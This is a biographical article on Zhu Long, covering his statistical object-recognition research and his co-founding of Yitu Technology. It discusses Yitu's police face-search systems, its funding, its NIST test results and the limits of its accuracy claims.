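# Zhu Long: from computer-vision research at UCLA to Yitu Technology

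## Education and research in computer vision

Zhu Long (朱珑), who goes by Leo Zhu in English, is a Chinese computer scientist and businessman. In 2012 he and Lin Chenxi founded Yitu Technology, a Shanghai company that became known for face recognition. Before that he spent about ten years in research, most of it on statistical methods for finding objects in photographs.

Computer vision is the study of how to make computers extract information from images, such as which objects are present. Face recognition is a branch of it that covers two tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Face identification means searching a database of many faces for the person in an image, as police do with a picture of an unknown suspect. For both tasks, engineers report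 a false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly labels as matches. At a rate of one in a million, a single comparison will almost never produce a false match, but a search through 100 million faces will produce about 100.

### Degrees and posts

Zhu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Northeastern University in China (not the one in Boston) in 2001 and a doctorate in statistics from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2008. Both dates come from the author biography in a journal article by Zhu, Chen and Yuille (2009), *Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Grammar-Markov Models for Object Categories*. His supervisor was Alan Yuille, who completed a doctorate in theoretical physics under Stephen Hawking before turning to vision, and who joined UCLA in 2002 after posts at MIT, Harvard and the Smith-Kettlewell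 Eye Research Institute. The *Alan Yuille* page on Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, also lists Zhu as Yuille's graduate student, with the year 2008. Song-Chun Zhu, whom Zhu and his co-authors thanked for discussions in the 2009 article, is a different person, a former UCLA professor in the same field.

The earliest paper on Zhu's own list of publications dates from 2002, before his doctorate. He wrote it with Harry Shum, Hongjiang Zhang and others, and it is about detecting faces seen from several angles. Face detection locates the faces in a picture but does not identify whose they are. The paper is the only one of the 19 on the list whose title mentions faces, and none of the titles concerns telling one person from another.

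After UCLA, Zhu became a postdoctoral associate in Bill Freeman's group at MIT. On his MIT page, he gave his interests as statistical machine learning, computational vision and graphics. The papers he listed there are consistent with this, dealing with object detection and, in one case from 2009, with learning and generating textures. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, says instead that he specialised in "brain science and computational photography", but his own page is the better evidence because he wrote it while he held the post.

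CompassList's *Leo Zhu (Zhu Long)* profile also lists a research fellowship at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, but gives no years for it or for the MIT post. The latest papers on the MIT page are from 2010, and ML Anthology's *Zhu, Leo* entry includes a 2012 paper with Li Wan and Rob Fergus, who was then on the NYU faculty. The fellowship therefore probably fell between those two years.

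### An object as a tree of parts

The idea that runs through Zhu's doctoral work was already present in 2005, when Zhu and Yuille represented an object as a tree in *A Hierarchical Compositional System for Rapid Object Detection*. The root stands for the whole object and the lower branches for simpler and simpler features. This is a compositional model, a statistical model that describes an object as parts made of smaller parts, with rules for how the parts may be arranged. The rules have to be loose because a horse's parts are in different positions when it drinks and when it runs.

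Zhu, Lin and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Structure Learning* (2008), gave the idea an exact form. At the bottom of their tree are "edgelets", short fragments of outline in one of four orientations. A few edgelets make a small part, a few small parts make a larger one, and so on up to the horse. Every node of the tree, written ν, has a position, an angle and a size, which together make up its state *z*. An arrangement of the whole tree then has a cost, which physicists' usage makes an "energy":

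$$E=\sum_{\nu\,\in\,\text{leaves}} f(d_\nu,z_\nu)\;+\sum_{\nu\,\in\,\text{parents}}\;\sum_{\mu,\rho,\tau} g(z_\mu,z_\rho,z_\tau)\;+\sum_{\nu\,\in\,\text{parents}} h(z_\nu;\text{children of }\nu)$$

The term *f* measures how badly an edgelet fits the image. It is small where the brightness change, *d*, is sharp and the edgelet runs along the boundary. The term *g* measures how far the triangle formed by each three children of a part (μ, ρ and τ) departs from the expected one. It uses only properties of the triangle that stay the same when the picture is moved, turned or enlarged, so a horse on a slope gets no larger a penalty than a horse on level ground. The term *h* is zero when a part's position and angle are the average of its children's, and a large penalty otherwise.

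The probability of an arrangement is *e* to the power −*E*, divided by a constant *Z* that makes all the probabilities add up to one. The arrangement with the lowest *E* is therefore the most probable. In an example with invented numbers, two patches of an image could both be the horse's hind leg. The first looks very like a leg, which adds only 2 to *E*, but it is far from where the leg should be relative to the torso, which adds 7. The second is blurred, which adds 4, but it is nearly in the right place, which adds only 1. The second patch is more likely to be the leg because its total is 5, compared with 9 for the first.

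A hundred edgelets can be arranged in too many ways to try them all, so the method also needs a shortcut. Zhu and his co-authors used the one from *Rapid Inference on a Novel AND/OR graph for Object Detection* (2007), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues. The program finds candidates for the smallest parts and combines them into candidates for the parts one level up. It discards those with poor scores, keeps only the best of any group that nearly coincide, and repeats the process until it reaches the root. This takes little computation because the program passes only each part's average position, angle and total size up the tree. However, it can discard a real part that scores poorly on its own, such as a leg in shadow, before the rest of the horse has been assembled to provide supporting evidence.

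The 2007 paper is also the earliest on Zhu's list that Lin Chenxi, then at Microsoft Research Asia, co-wrote. Lin co-wrote six of the 19 entries: four conference papers from 2007 and 2008 and two journal articles based on them. Yuanhao Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, co-wrote 16, as many as Yuille.

### Learning a horse from twelve photographs

In the 2007 work the researchers had designed the tree for a horse by hand. Learning the tree from pictures is harder, and the 2009 article by Zhu and colleagues, submitted in early 2007, was a first attempt. They built models out of triangles of distinctive image features, adding a triangle whenever it improved the fit, and allowed a model to contain alternatives for different appearances of the same object. On 13 categories from the Caltech collections, a standard set of test photographs, most scores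 were above 90 percent. A score of 90 percent means that the program found 90 percent of the pictures with the object and raised a false alarm on 10 percent of those without. A further 26 categories averaged 87.6 percent. Rotating the pictures by any angle had little effect on performance. The researchers also reported a known criticism of the Caltech photographs, that a program can do well on them by picking up features of the background.

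Those models used a handful of distinctive features per object. Edgelets are far more numerous and all look alike. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning*, Zhu and colleagues considered an object with about 100 edgelets in an image with about 5,000. Testing every way of matching them would mean 5,000 to the power 100 trials, a number with about 370 digits. Instead they let the program grow its own dictionary of parts from the bottom up. At each level it combines nearby parts in threes and clusters the combinations that have similar shapes. It then applies two filters. "Suspicious coincidence" keeps a combination only if it occurs in at least 90 percent of the training images, on the reasoning that clutter does not repeat itself. "Competitive exclusion", a term from ecology, removes a combination when a better one explains the same patch of image. The counts for the horse show how much work the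 filters do:

| Level | Combinations | Clusters | Left after suspicious coincidence | Left after competitive exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167,431 | 14,684 | 262 | 48 |
| 2 | 2,034,851 | 741,662 | 995 | 116 |
| 3 | 2,135,467 | 1,012,777 | 305 | 53 |
| 4 | 236,955 | 72,620 | 30 | 2 |

The whole bottom-up pass took eight minutes. A top-down pass then added parts that the filters had wrongly rejected. For example, the place where a horse's legs join its torso varies too much at close range to count as a coincidence, but the legs and torso keep a regular relation at a larger scale. The low levels of the finished dictionary held lines, curves and junctions that could belong to any object, and the high levels held parts of horses.

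The training set was 12 photographs. On 316 test photographs, the model separated horse from background with 93.3 percent accuracy, taking about 17 seconds for each. The team's hand-built model of 2007 had reached about 91 percent. An outside method called LOCUS had scored 93.1 percent on 200 images, but the test sets differed, so the 0.2-point gap does not show that the new model was better. Two other outside methods had scored 95 and 96 percent, though one started from the horse's rough position and the other was tested on only five images. The new model is notable for how little it needed to reach its accuracy, since several of its rivals learned from images in which a person had traced the outline.

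"Without labels" needs a qualification, because someone had chosen 12 pictures that each contained a horse. Zhu and his co-authors call this setting "weakly supervised" in the 2009 article and keep "unsupervised" for the case where the program does not know which pictures contain the object. The team also learned models of faces, pianos, butterflies and other things from 12 pictures of each, but published only drawings of these models, without accuracy figures.

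### Parsing the human body

People are harder to parse than horses because their limbs move more and their clothes differ. *Max Margin AND/OR Graph Learning for Parsing the Human Body* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2008), again written with Lin, handles this variation by using two kinds of node in the tree. An AND node combines all its children, such as a torso, a left leg and a right leg, into a body. An OR node picks exactly one of its children, such as a straight or a bent left leg. Because the choices at each level multiply, this fairly small graph covered 98 poses. The researchers designed it by hand and left out the arms.

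What the program learned was how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Students marked the body parts in 156 pictures from the internet. For a picture $x_i$ with the correct parse $y_i$, the training looks for weights *w* that satisfy, for every wrong parse *y*,

$$\langle w,\Psi(x_i,y_i)\rangle-\langle w,\Psi(x_i,y)\rangle\;\ge\;L(y_i,y)-\xi_i$$

Ψ is the list of measurements for a parse (brightness, edges, the shapes of triangles and so on), and the angle brackets stand for multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding the results. *L* counts the parts that are clearly out of place. The correct parse must score higher than a wrong one by a margin that grows with the size of the error, and ξ allows for pictures where this is impossible. This "max-margin" training avoids computing the constant *Z*, which would require a sum over all possible arrangements.

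The test used 48 photographs of baseball players. Praveen Srinivasan and Jianbo Shi had the best earlier results on them, with a program that produced a list of guesses from which a person picked the best. The new program gave one answer per picture. Its average error in placing body parts was slightly smaller than that of the best of Srinivasan and Shi's top ten guesses, and its outlines overlapped the true ones clearly more than theirs did. The overlap comparison is more reliable because the position errors were measured at different points, 27 along the body's outline for one program and five joints for the other. The new program took three minutes to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels, which was too slow for uses such as live video.

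### Sharing parts between objects

Both 2008 papers treat one kind of object at a time. A system that has to recognise thousands of kinds would be far too slow if it ran a separate search for each, and Zhu worked on this problem at MIT. Different objects can share parts, so a program can use the same leg detector for horses, cows and yaks. If ten objects have four parts each, searching an image for every part of every object takes 40 part searches. If the ten objects share a set of 12 parts, the program needs only 12 searches and can reuse the results when it assembles each object.

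*Part and appearance sharing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2010) applied this approach to objects seen from different sides. Yuille was a co-author, as were Antonio Torralba and Freeman, both at MIT. The system has a separate tree for each pairing of object and viewpoint, such as a car from the front or a car from the side, and training encourages the trees to use the same subparts. Trees for the same object also share cues about its appearance, since a car has the same paint and metal on every side. Sharing saves time and also reduces the number of examples needed, because pictures of one object help to train the parts of another. The paper reported state-of-the-art performance on four public datasets. *Latent Hierarchical Structural Learning for Object Detection* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2010) showed that trees with three layers outperformed the two-layer models of Pedro Felzenszwalb and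 colleagues, then the leading method in object detection, on all 20 object classes tested.

How much sharing saves in general is a mathematical question, and Yuille went on to study it after Zhu had left. Yuille and Mottaghi (2013), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, wrote that their models "are based on the work of L. Zhu and his collaborators". Yuille was one of those collaborators, so this is hardly an outside endorsement, but it does indicate whom the senior author regarded as the lead. Their version places parts on fixed grids that get coarser towards the top of the tree, and it finds the best arrangement exactly, with no discarding of weak candidates. The score φ of a part at position *x* is

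$$\phi(x)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_r}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i(x_i)+\log P(x_1,\dots,x_r\mid x)\Big\}$$

This is the energy formula with its sign reversed, so a higher score is better. It adds the scores of the *r* subparts to a term for how probable their arrangement is, with the subparts in the best available positions. The letters T and L, for example, both consist of a horizontal and a vertical bar, so they share the φ scores for the two bars and differ only in the arrangement term.

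The gain depends on how the number of different parts grows from one level to the next. In favourable cases, the time needed rises only in proportion to the number of levels, while the number of objects rises exponentially. In others, sharing gives an ordinary computer little advantage, although hardware that runs many detectors in parallel still benefits. In the invented example, if the ten objects needed 38 different parts between them, sharing would save only two of the 40 searches.

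### The turn to deep learning

In 2012 a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field had adopted deep networks. A deep network also works in layers, from edges up to whole objects, but nobody specifies what a part is or how parts should fit together. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers on labelled pictures are correct. This takes far more than 12 photographs, but once researchers had a million labelled images and fast graphics processors to train on, accuracy mattered much more than learning from so few examples.

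Yuille's group at UCLA also adopted deep learning, but continued to assemble objects from parts. In *Pose-Guided Human Parsing with Deep-Learned Features*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2015) returned to dividing a human body into parts. (This Zhu is Jun Zhu, not Zhu Long.) They used a deep network to predict the joints, judged each candidate part using other learned features, and then looked for the best combination of candidates. *CBMM Memo 031*, a later version of the part-sharing analysis, argues that compositional models can run on an architecture much like a deep convolutional network while keeping their parts explicit. The approach still has advocates. *Visual compositionality*, an overview on a University of Illinois Chicago website, lists Yuille's recursive models beside Song-Chun Zhu's and Felzenszwalb's, and credits such methods with learning from limited data, coping with hidden parts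 and giving results that people can interpret.

Zhu had begun working with neural networks before most of this happened. In 2012, the year he and Lin started Yitu, he published *A Hybrid Neural Network-Latent Topic Model* with Wan and Fergus. The paper combined a neural network with a topic model, a statistical method that describes each item in a collection as a mixture of themes.

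## Founding and building Yitu, 2012 to 2020

Zhu returned to China in 2012, and that September he and Lin founded Yitu in Shanghai. The month comes from Yitu's *人工智能独角兽|依图2019校园招聘* (2018), a recruiting notice for students. They already knew each other's work, since Lin had co-written the papers on horses and baseball players. It is unclear why they started a company together, but Lin had spent the years since those papers running a large engineering project, which Zhu had never done as a researcher.

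According to CompassList's *Lin Chenxi* profile, Lin worked on machine learning, computer vision, information retrieval and distributed systems at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2008 he moved to Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba. He was its first director of technology, and until 2012 he led more than 100 senior engineers in building Apsara, software that makes a very large number of computers work as one. Other sources describe his job at Alibaba Cloud more modestly. Lentino (2019), in *This Chinese facial recognition start-up can identify a person in seconds*, a CNBC profile of Yitu, calls him a senior expert, and AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, calls him an engineer.

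Zhu became chief executive and Lin chief technology officer. Li's South China Morning Post article *Chinese facial recognition start-up eyes global opportunities beyond public security* describes Lin as responsible for product research and development.

*Yitu IPO on Track* (Fu, 2020) dates Yitu's founding to 2014 rather than 2012. That is too late for the business itself, because the venture fund ZhenFund had already invested in 2013. Fu was writing about Yitu's plan to sell Chinese depositary receipts, which are securities traded in mainland China that represent shares in a company registered abroad. Chinese start-ups often set up a foreign parent company when they raise money from large funds, and Yitu raised money from such funds in 2014. Fu does not explain the date, but it may be when the parent company was founded or when Yitu received its first large investment.

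### A contract for number plates

Zhu chose security as Yitu's first market although he had no clients and no background in the industry. He told China Daily how Yitu won its first order, in an article available from Xinhua Silk Road as *Yitu's apps give security the technological edge* (2018). He got three minutes with the deputy chief of a city's public security bureau, who was too busy to hear the presentation Zhu had prepared. The officer told him that the bureau's computers could recognise barely 30 percent of false number plates, and that the bureau would use Yitu's technology if it got above 70 percent. Three months later, Yitu won the contract with a system that reached 90 percent.

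If a car carries a false plate copied from another car, a camera can read the number correctly without detecting the fraud. One way to detect it is to recognise the car's make and model and compare them with the registration record. Zhu had studied this kind of object recognition for a decade, but he did not tell China Daily whether Yitu's system worked this way.

The only source for these figures is Zhu, who gave them about six years later and named neither the city nor the officer. The figures also leave out false alarms. A system could catch every false plate by flagging every car, so the 90 percent figure means little without the number of innocent drivers flagged. As a hypothetical example, if 100 cars in 100,000 had false plates, a system that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other cars would send the police after 90 offenders and 999 innocent drivers. Yitu's system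 presumably did better, since the bureau bought it.

Besides paying Yitu, police departments needed images matched in real time and held large amounts of data that could help train its system. For these reasons, Zhu called the security industry "the native soil to nurture facial recognition technologies". Yitu's dependence on customers with millions of photographs was a reversal of his research at UCLA, where he had tried to teach a computer what a horse looks like from only 12 images.

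### From cars to faces, banks and hospitals

Vehicles remained part of the business for years. In 2015 Yitu and Alibaba Cloud, Lin's former employer, built a traffic-data system for police in Guizhou province. That year, police in Suzhou caught a burglar ten minutes after the crime with the help of Yitu's technology, which picked out the right car among hundreds in surveillance video. This account comes from Dou (2018), in *China's AI Unicorn Yitu Tech Triples Series C Funding*.

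Yitu became known for Dragonfly Eye, a face-search system for the police. By late 2017 more than 20 provincial security departments and more than 150 municipal security systems were using it, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies’ AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities*, which cited an interview with Zhu in the South China Morning Post. China Daily, citing CNBC, reported that over 300 cities were using it by 2018. Yitu also supplied a system for the Gongbei border crossing between Zhuhai and Macau, where fewer than a dozen customs officers watch for smugglers among 400,000 travellers a day. Cameras photograph everyone, and the system flags people who cross several times in one day, as smugglers tend to do.

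To sell to more police forces, Yitu formed a joint venture in 2016 with Synthesis, a company with years of experience in identity-recognition equipment. Yitu supplied the algorithms and Synthesis the hardware. Xiang Yang, an analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated research centre, told China Daily that such partnerships help because conditions such as lighting affect how accurate face recognition is.

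Banks usually know who a customer claims to be, so they mostly need face verification, a simpler task that takes a single comparison. TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, reported that in 2015 Yitu developed a system for China Merchants Bank that let customers withdraw cash using their face instead of a card, and that the bank extended it to 2,000 cash machines. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank (SPDB) used Yitu's software to check clients' identities.

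Medicine was Yitu's biggest departure from facial recognition. By 2018 the company was selling programs that look for lung cancer in chest CT scans, estimate a child's bone age from X-rays and help diagnose children's illnesses. It also built a search engine for medical records, which doctors otherwise had to sift by hand for their research. Wu Shuang, a research scientist at Yitu, told TechNode that training the engine to handle medical jargon was hard. The company was then working with 30 of China's top 100 hospitals. Later in 2018 it announced a speech-recognition system for Mandarin and went on to develop AI chips.

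Yitu opened an office in Singapore in January 2018 and a research and development centre there in January 2019. Lentino treats the two as one event and dates the first office to 2019, but Biometric Update's *YITU Technology* page lists them separately. Zhu described Singapore as "a strategic location for us to begin our overseas ventures" and named Europe and Africa as the next targets. Yitu also opened a London office in 2018. By then the Malaysian police were using Dragonfly Eye, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu wins Shanghai government contract and considers IPO on city’s new exchange*. When the US imposed sanctions on Yitu in October 2019, most of its foreign business still consisted of plans and offices.

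### Investors and valuation

AVCJ gives the fullest history of the early funding rounds. FinanceAsia's *Yitu extends Chinese AI fundraising spree* gives a valuation for the June 2018 round, and Chen's *Computer Vision Startup Yitu Nabs $100 Million in Funding* (2018) covers the July round. The last row of the table comes from madri+d's start-up directory entry, *YITU Technology*.

| Round | Date | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
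|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | 2013 | Not published | ZhenFund | Not published |
| Series A | 2014 | Not published | Sequoia Capital China, Gaorong Capital | Not published |
| Series B | 2016 | Not published | Yunfeng Capital (lead) | Not published |
| Series C | May 2017 | 380 million yuan (about $55 million) | Hillhouse Capital, with the four earlier investors | Not published |
| Series C+ | June 2018 | $200 million | Gaocheng Capital, ICBC International, SPDB International | About $2.3 billion |
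| Series C+, second part | July 2018 | $100 million | China Industrial Asset Management | Over $2.3 billion |
| Later round | After July 2018 | $30 million | Not published | $2.4 billion |

Sources disagree on several details. AVCJ names Hillhouse as leader of the Series C round, while China Daily names Yunfeng and Sequoia. Dou implies that this round took place in May 2018, a month before the next one, but China Daily had already described it in April 2018, so 2017 must be correct. Dou also says the ICBC and SPDB units invested as early as 2016, whereas FinanceAsia counts them as new investors in 2018. Either way, by mid-2018 the parent banks were both customers and, through these units, part-owners.

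The published funding totals can be reconciled. The three rounds of 2017 and 2018 with known amounts come to about $355 million. The later $30 million round brings the total to about $385 million, close to madri+d's figure of $382 million. Fu's figure of over $300 million is therefore correct but imprecise. Lentino's figure of over $400 million, from May 2019, requires at least another $45 million, or $15 million if the later round had already closed. The angel, A and B rounds could easily have supplied that, since investors never published the amounts.

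Exchange rates explain much of the spread in valuations. Yicai Global's *Didi Ranks 2nd on CNBC's 2019 Disruptor 50 List* puts Yitu's valuation after the June 2018 round at 15 billion yuan, which it converts to $2.2 billion at the yuan's weaker 2019 rate. The same sum was worth about $2.3 billion at the June 2018 rate. Lentino's $2 billion looks rounded. By any of these figures, Yitu was worth about half as much as SenseTime, its largest Chinese rival, which investors valued at more than $4.5 billion in May 2018.

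### What the American tests measured

Yitu's claim to be among the best in the world was based on tests run by the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, uses photographs that companies have not seen to test the programs they submit. Biometric Update reported in September 2017 that Yitu had come first in four categories of NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. In November it reported that Yitu had also come first for face identification accuracy in the Face Recognition Prize Challenge, a contest held by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Yitu beat more than 12 other companies in that contest. It led NIST's ranking again in June 2018 and still led in November.

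For the vendor test, Yitu published an accuracy of 95.5 percent at a false match rate of one in 10 million. A face-recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets the score above which the pair counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. At a threshold strict enough to falsely match only one in 10 million pairs of different people, Yitu's program recognised the same person in 95.5 percent of cases. Lentino attributes the 95.5 percent to the IARPA contest, but Yitu's notice ties it to the NIST test. Lentino also leaves out the false match rate, which is needed to interpret the accuracy.

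First place in these tests was a real achievement, because NIST chose the photographs and did the scoring. But the tests measured an algorithm, and the police buy a whole system. The photographs in the vendor test, which Chen said came from the US Department of Homeland Security, could not show how Dragonfly Eye would cope with dim light and half-turned heads in a Chinese metro station. A single average also hides differences between groups of people. Jake Laperruque of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, told CNBC that much face-recognition technology was badly flawed, especially for women and people of colour. He was criticising the whole industry, and Yitu's published figure has no breakdown by group to show whether the criticism applies to its algorithm.

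A score that led the world in 2017 would be unremarkable today. In late 2018 NIST found that the best programs failed in only 0.2 percent of searches with good photographs, which Biometric Update summed up as a twentyfold improvement. That figure is for identification and is not comparable with Yitu's 4.5 percent. Yitu was still doing well in the verification test in September 2019. NIST's programme continues, and has been called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation since 2023. The best programs now fail in about 0.1 percent or less of identification searches with good photographs.

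### Had machines overtaken people by 2015?

In the 2017 interview, Zhu said that "AI had already beaten humans in face-verification tasks" two years earlier, and that Yitu's algorithm was better at them than customs officials. The first claim holds for one well-known test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which uses news photographs. People correctly judge whether two of the photographs show the same person about 97.5 percent of the time, and by 2015 several programs had passed 99 percent.

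Most of those pairs are fairly easy, and the people were not experts. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and his colleagues published a comparison that used harder pairs and included professional forensic examiners. Four programs from 2015 to 2017 all scored within the human range, but only the newest did better than the median examiner. Programs had therefore overtaken ordinary people on ordinary photographs by 2015, and they caught up with trained specialists at about the time Zhu was speaking. His comparison with customs officials may well have been right by 2017, but he cited no trial of Yitu's program against them.

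Zhu added that machines had improved by a factor of 1,000 in two years. He may have meant the false match rate, which would have had to fall from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, but nobody can check the claim without knowing what he was measuring.

### Two billion faces in seconds

Zhu's most quoted claim comes from the same interview, by Aldama, in *China's big brother*. He said Yitu's machines could easily recognise a person "among at least 2 billion people in a matter of seconds". Lentino repeated this as a description of Dragonfly Eye's database, but the database held 1.8 billion photographs, 320 million of them from China's ports, airports and other border points, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facial Recognition Algorithms -- Plus 1.8 Billion Photos -- Leads to 567 Arrests*. One person can appear in many photographs, and China has about 1.4 billion people. Zhu's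 figure was therefore a claim about what the system could handle, and no outside test of that size has come to light.

The speed is believable. Lin gave Li a figure of three seconds for 1.4 billion faces, and TechNode reported one second for over a billion. At those rates, a search of 2 billion would take between two and just over four seconds. A face-search system converts each stored photograph into a list of numbers in advance, so a search compares lists rather than pictures. Many computers can share this work, and doubling their number can make the search roughly twice as fast.

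More computers do nothing for accuracy. The expected number of false matches is still the false match rate, *f*, times the number of other people in the database, *N*. The chance of getting none at all, if the comparisons are independent, is

$$(1-f)^N\approx e^{-Nf}$$

Yitu's own false match rate of one in 10 million gives the following results:

| Faces searched | Expected false matches | Chance of no false match |
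|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 12 million | 1.2 | 30 percent |
| 1.4 billion | 140 | Practically zero |
| 2 billion | 200 | Practically zero |

So a search of 2 billion faces would return about 200 wrong people, along with the right one 95.5 percent of the time. The real number of wrong people could be higher, because people of the same sex, age and ancestry resemble one another more than people picked at random do, and a national database contains many people who share all three. To get the average down to one false match, Yitu would need a false match rate of one in 2 billion, which is 200 times stricter, and at that threshold the program would miss the right person more than 4.5 percent of the time.

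Zhu could fairly reply that the police do not need a single answer. The system can sort its matches by score, and if the right person is usually near the top, a detective can check the first 20 against other evidence. That is useful for investigating a serious crime, provided the officer treats the list as a set of leads, but it falls well short of recognising someone "very easily".

Continuous surveillance leaves less time for such checks. If a border post with Gongbei's 400,000 daily travellers compared each of them with a list of 10,000 wanted people (an invented figure), it would make 4 billion comparisons a day. At one false match in 10 million, that would produce about 400 false alarms, or more than 30 for each of a dozen officers to clear. Biometric Update reported that Dragonfly Eye led to the capture of 567 suspects in its first three months on the Shanghai Metro. The published accounts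 do not include the number of other passengers it flagged, which matters equally in judging how well it worked there.

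## Zhu's views on AI and the dispute over police use

In the interview that Aldama published in late 2017, Zhu predicted that AI would change the world more than the industrial revolution had. "People waste time discussing whether it's all hype or the real thing," he said, in words that Biometric Update also quoted, when face recognition "already shows how real it can get". He gave no date or measure for the change, so nobody can test the prediction. His evidence was also much narrower than his conclusion, since it concerned a single task. He added that Yitu's algorithm could find a person among millions from a photograph 25 or 30 years old, but he cited no test of this claim, and ageing is one of the harder problems in face recognition.

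Zhu's case for police use began with Shanghai's size. Policing its 24 million people "would be impossible without technology", he said in a passage carried by Daily Sabah's *Shanghai’s new AI surveillance instantaneously recognizes 2 million faces* (2017). The city already had the cameras, but officers could not watch all the video, and searching it by hand took too long. Software could do both with the existing equipment. A few months later, he also told China Daily that the police had plentiful data and urgent demand.

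That explains why the police made a good first customer. Zhu did not go on to ask whether they should have such a tool. He said crime had fallen markedly where they used it, but he gave no figures. Crediting Yitu with the fall would require knowing how crime changed over the same period in similar cities without the system.

### The 567 suspects

Dragonfly Eye began flagging faces on the Shanghai metro in January 2017. In its first three months there, 567 suspects were caught, about six a day, on a network that then carried nearly 10 million trips a day.

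Shanghai's figure of roughly 190 people caught a month looks high compared with Moscow's. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (2019) reported that up to 10 criminals a month were caught on that city's metro. Better software could explain the difference, but so could more cameras, a longer list of wanted people or a looser definition of a suspect. The totals also count everyone caught equally, however serious the crime.

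The number of alerts matters most. If the system raised 700 alerts to produce the 567 captures, four in five were right, which would be an excellent result. If it raised 57,000, only one in 100 was right, and the police had to deal with more than 600 false alerts every day. The published figure is compatible with both. A fair judgement would also require the size of the wanted list, the number of wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed, the offences involved, and how many of the 567 the courts convicted.

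Other police forces do publish some of this information. *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, from London's Metropolitan Police, reports more than 100 arrests in three months, one for every 34 minutes of use, or a little under 60 hours of use in total. A third of the arrests were for violence against women and girls. The force's published deployment records also include the number of false alerts. No comparable record from Shanghai has come to light.

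### A chip built around an algorithm

On 9 May 2019 Yitu launched its own AI chip, QuestCore (求索 in Chinese), in partnership with the chip start-up ThinkForce. Clarke reports in *Chinese AI startup preps accelerator IC samples* that ThinkForce was founded in 2017 and had raised 450 million yuan from Yitu and three of Yitu's investors, Yunfeng, Sequoia Capital China and Hillhouse.

Huanqiu's *创新故事:“求索”芯片亮相上海* (2019), a reprint from the People's Daily, gives Zhu's reasons for making a chip. For half a century, computing had grown cheaper because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors into the same area. Zhu argued that this trend, known as Moore's law, would run into physical limits, while algorithms were improving very fast. He said the accuracy of Yitu's face recognition had risen a millionfold in four years, again without saying what he was measuring. He concluded that further gains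 would have to come from designing the chip to suit the algorithm, an approach he called "algorithm is chip" (算法即芯片).

Designing a chip for a specific kind of network is a sound engineering idea. A face-recognition network of that period spent most of its time on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and adds up the products. A general-purpose graphics processor can do this, but it also has circuits for other work. A company that knows exactly which network it will run can leave those circuits out, use less precise arithmetic where precision does not matter, and save power by keeping data close to the circuits that need it. However, the specialised chip may run other kinds of network badly, and from late 2020 many vision researchers moved to transformers, which rely much less on convolution.

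Yitu gave QuestCore's performance as up to 15 trillion operations a second at no more than 20 watts. China Daily's *Chinese AI start-up launches groundbreaking chip* (2019) reported the company's claim that it analysed images two to five times faster than similar products using the same power. Yitu's comparison was with Nvidia's P4, a processor from 2016. Nvidia had announced a successor, the T4, eight months before QuestCore's launch. Set beside Nvidia's published figures, and assuming that all three count the same low-precision operations, the chips compare as follows:

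| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Maximum watts | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P4 (2016) | 22 | 75 | 0.29 |
| Yitu QuestCore (2019) | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Nvidia T4 (2018) | 130 | 70 | 1.86 |

On peak figures, the claim holds against the P4 but not the T4. These figures are a rough guide, because a chip rarely reaches its peak in real work, and one tuned to Yitu's own algorithm might come closer. No independent test of the claim has come to light. Zhu nevertheless called the chip competitive with Nvidia's, according to SHINE's *AI chip with world-class algorithm launched*.

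At the launch, a server the size of a laptop handled 200 cameras and matched several hundred members of the audience to their photographs within a second, with few or no errors. This demonstrated the system's speed but was weak evidence of its accuracy, because matching 300 people against 300 photographs takes only 90,000 comparisons, and at Yitu's published false match rate of one in 10 million, even a single error would be unlikely. Yitu also said a system that had needed 16 cabinets of servers would now need one, halving construction costs and cutting running costs by 80 percent. Zhu spoke of airports and railway stations with 10,000 cameras, which would need 50 servers at 200 cameras each.

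It is unclear what became of QuestCore. Biometric Update's *Yitu to develop national open AI platform for computer vision* reported that Yitu showed the chip at a computer-vision conference in Seoul in late 2019 and introduced a new chief technology officer, Yan Shuicheng, in the post Lin had held. There is little record of the chip after that. By the time of the conference, the United States had restricted Yitu's access to American technology, including the design software most chip companies depend on, but it is only a guess that this held the chip back.

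### One remark on risk

Zhu has said very little publicly about the dangers of AI. Aldama asked him about two criticisms at once, one from Human Rights Watch about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and one from Elon Musk about the potential danger of AI in general. Zhu replied that as a scientist he was curious how far technology could go, "but I do partly agree with that view and I share the concern."

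It is unclear what Zhu was agreeing with. Human Rights Watch objects to how a government uses software that works, while Musk's best-known warnings are about AI that escapes human control, and a person can hold either view without the other. No known statement by Zhu addresses regulation, long-term risk or what the police should be forbidden to do, and his opinions on these subjects can't be inferred from his silence.

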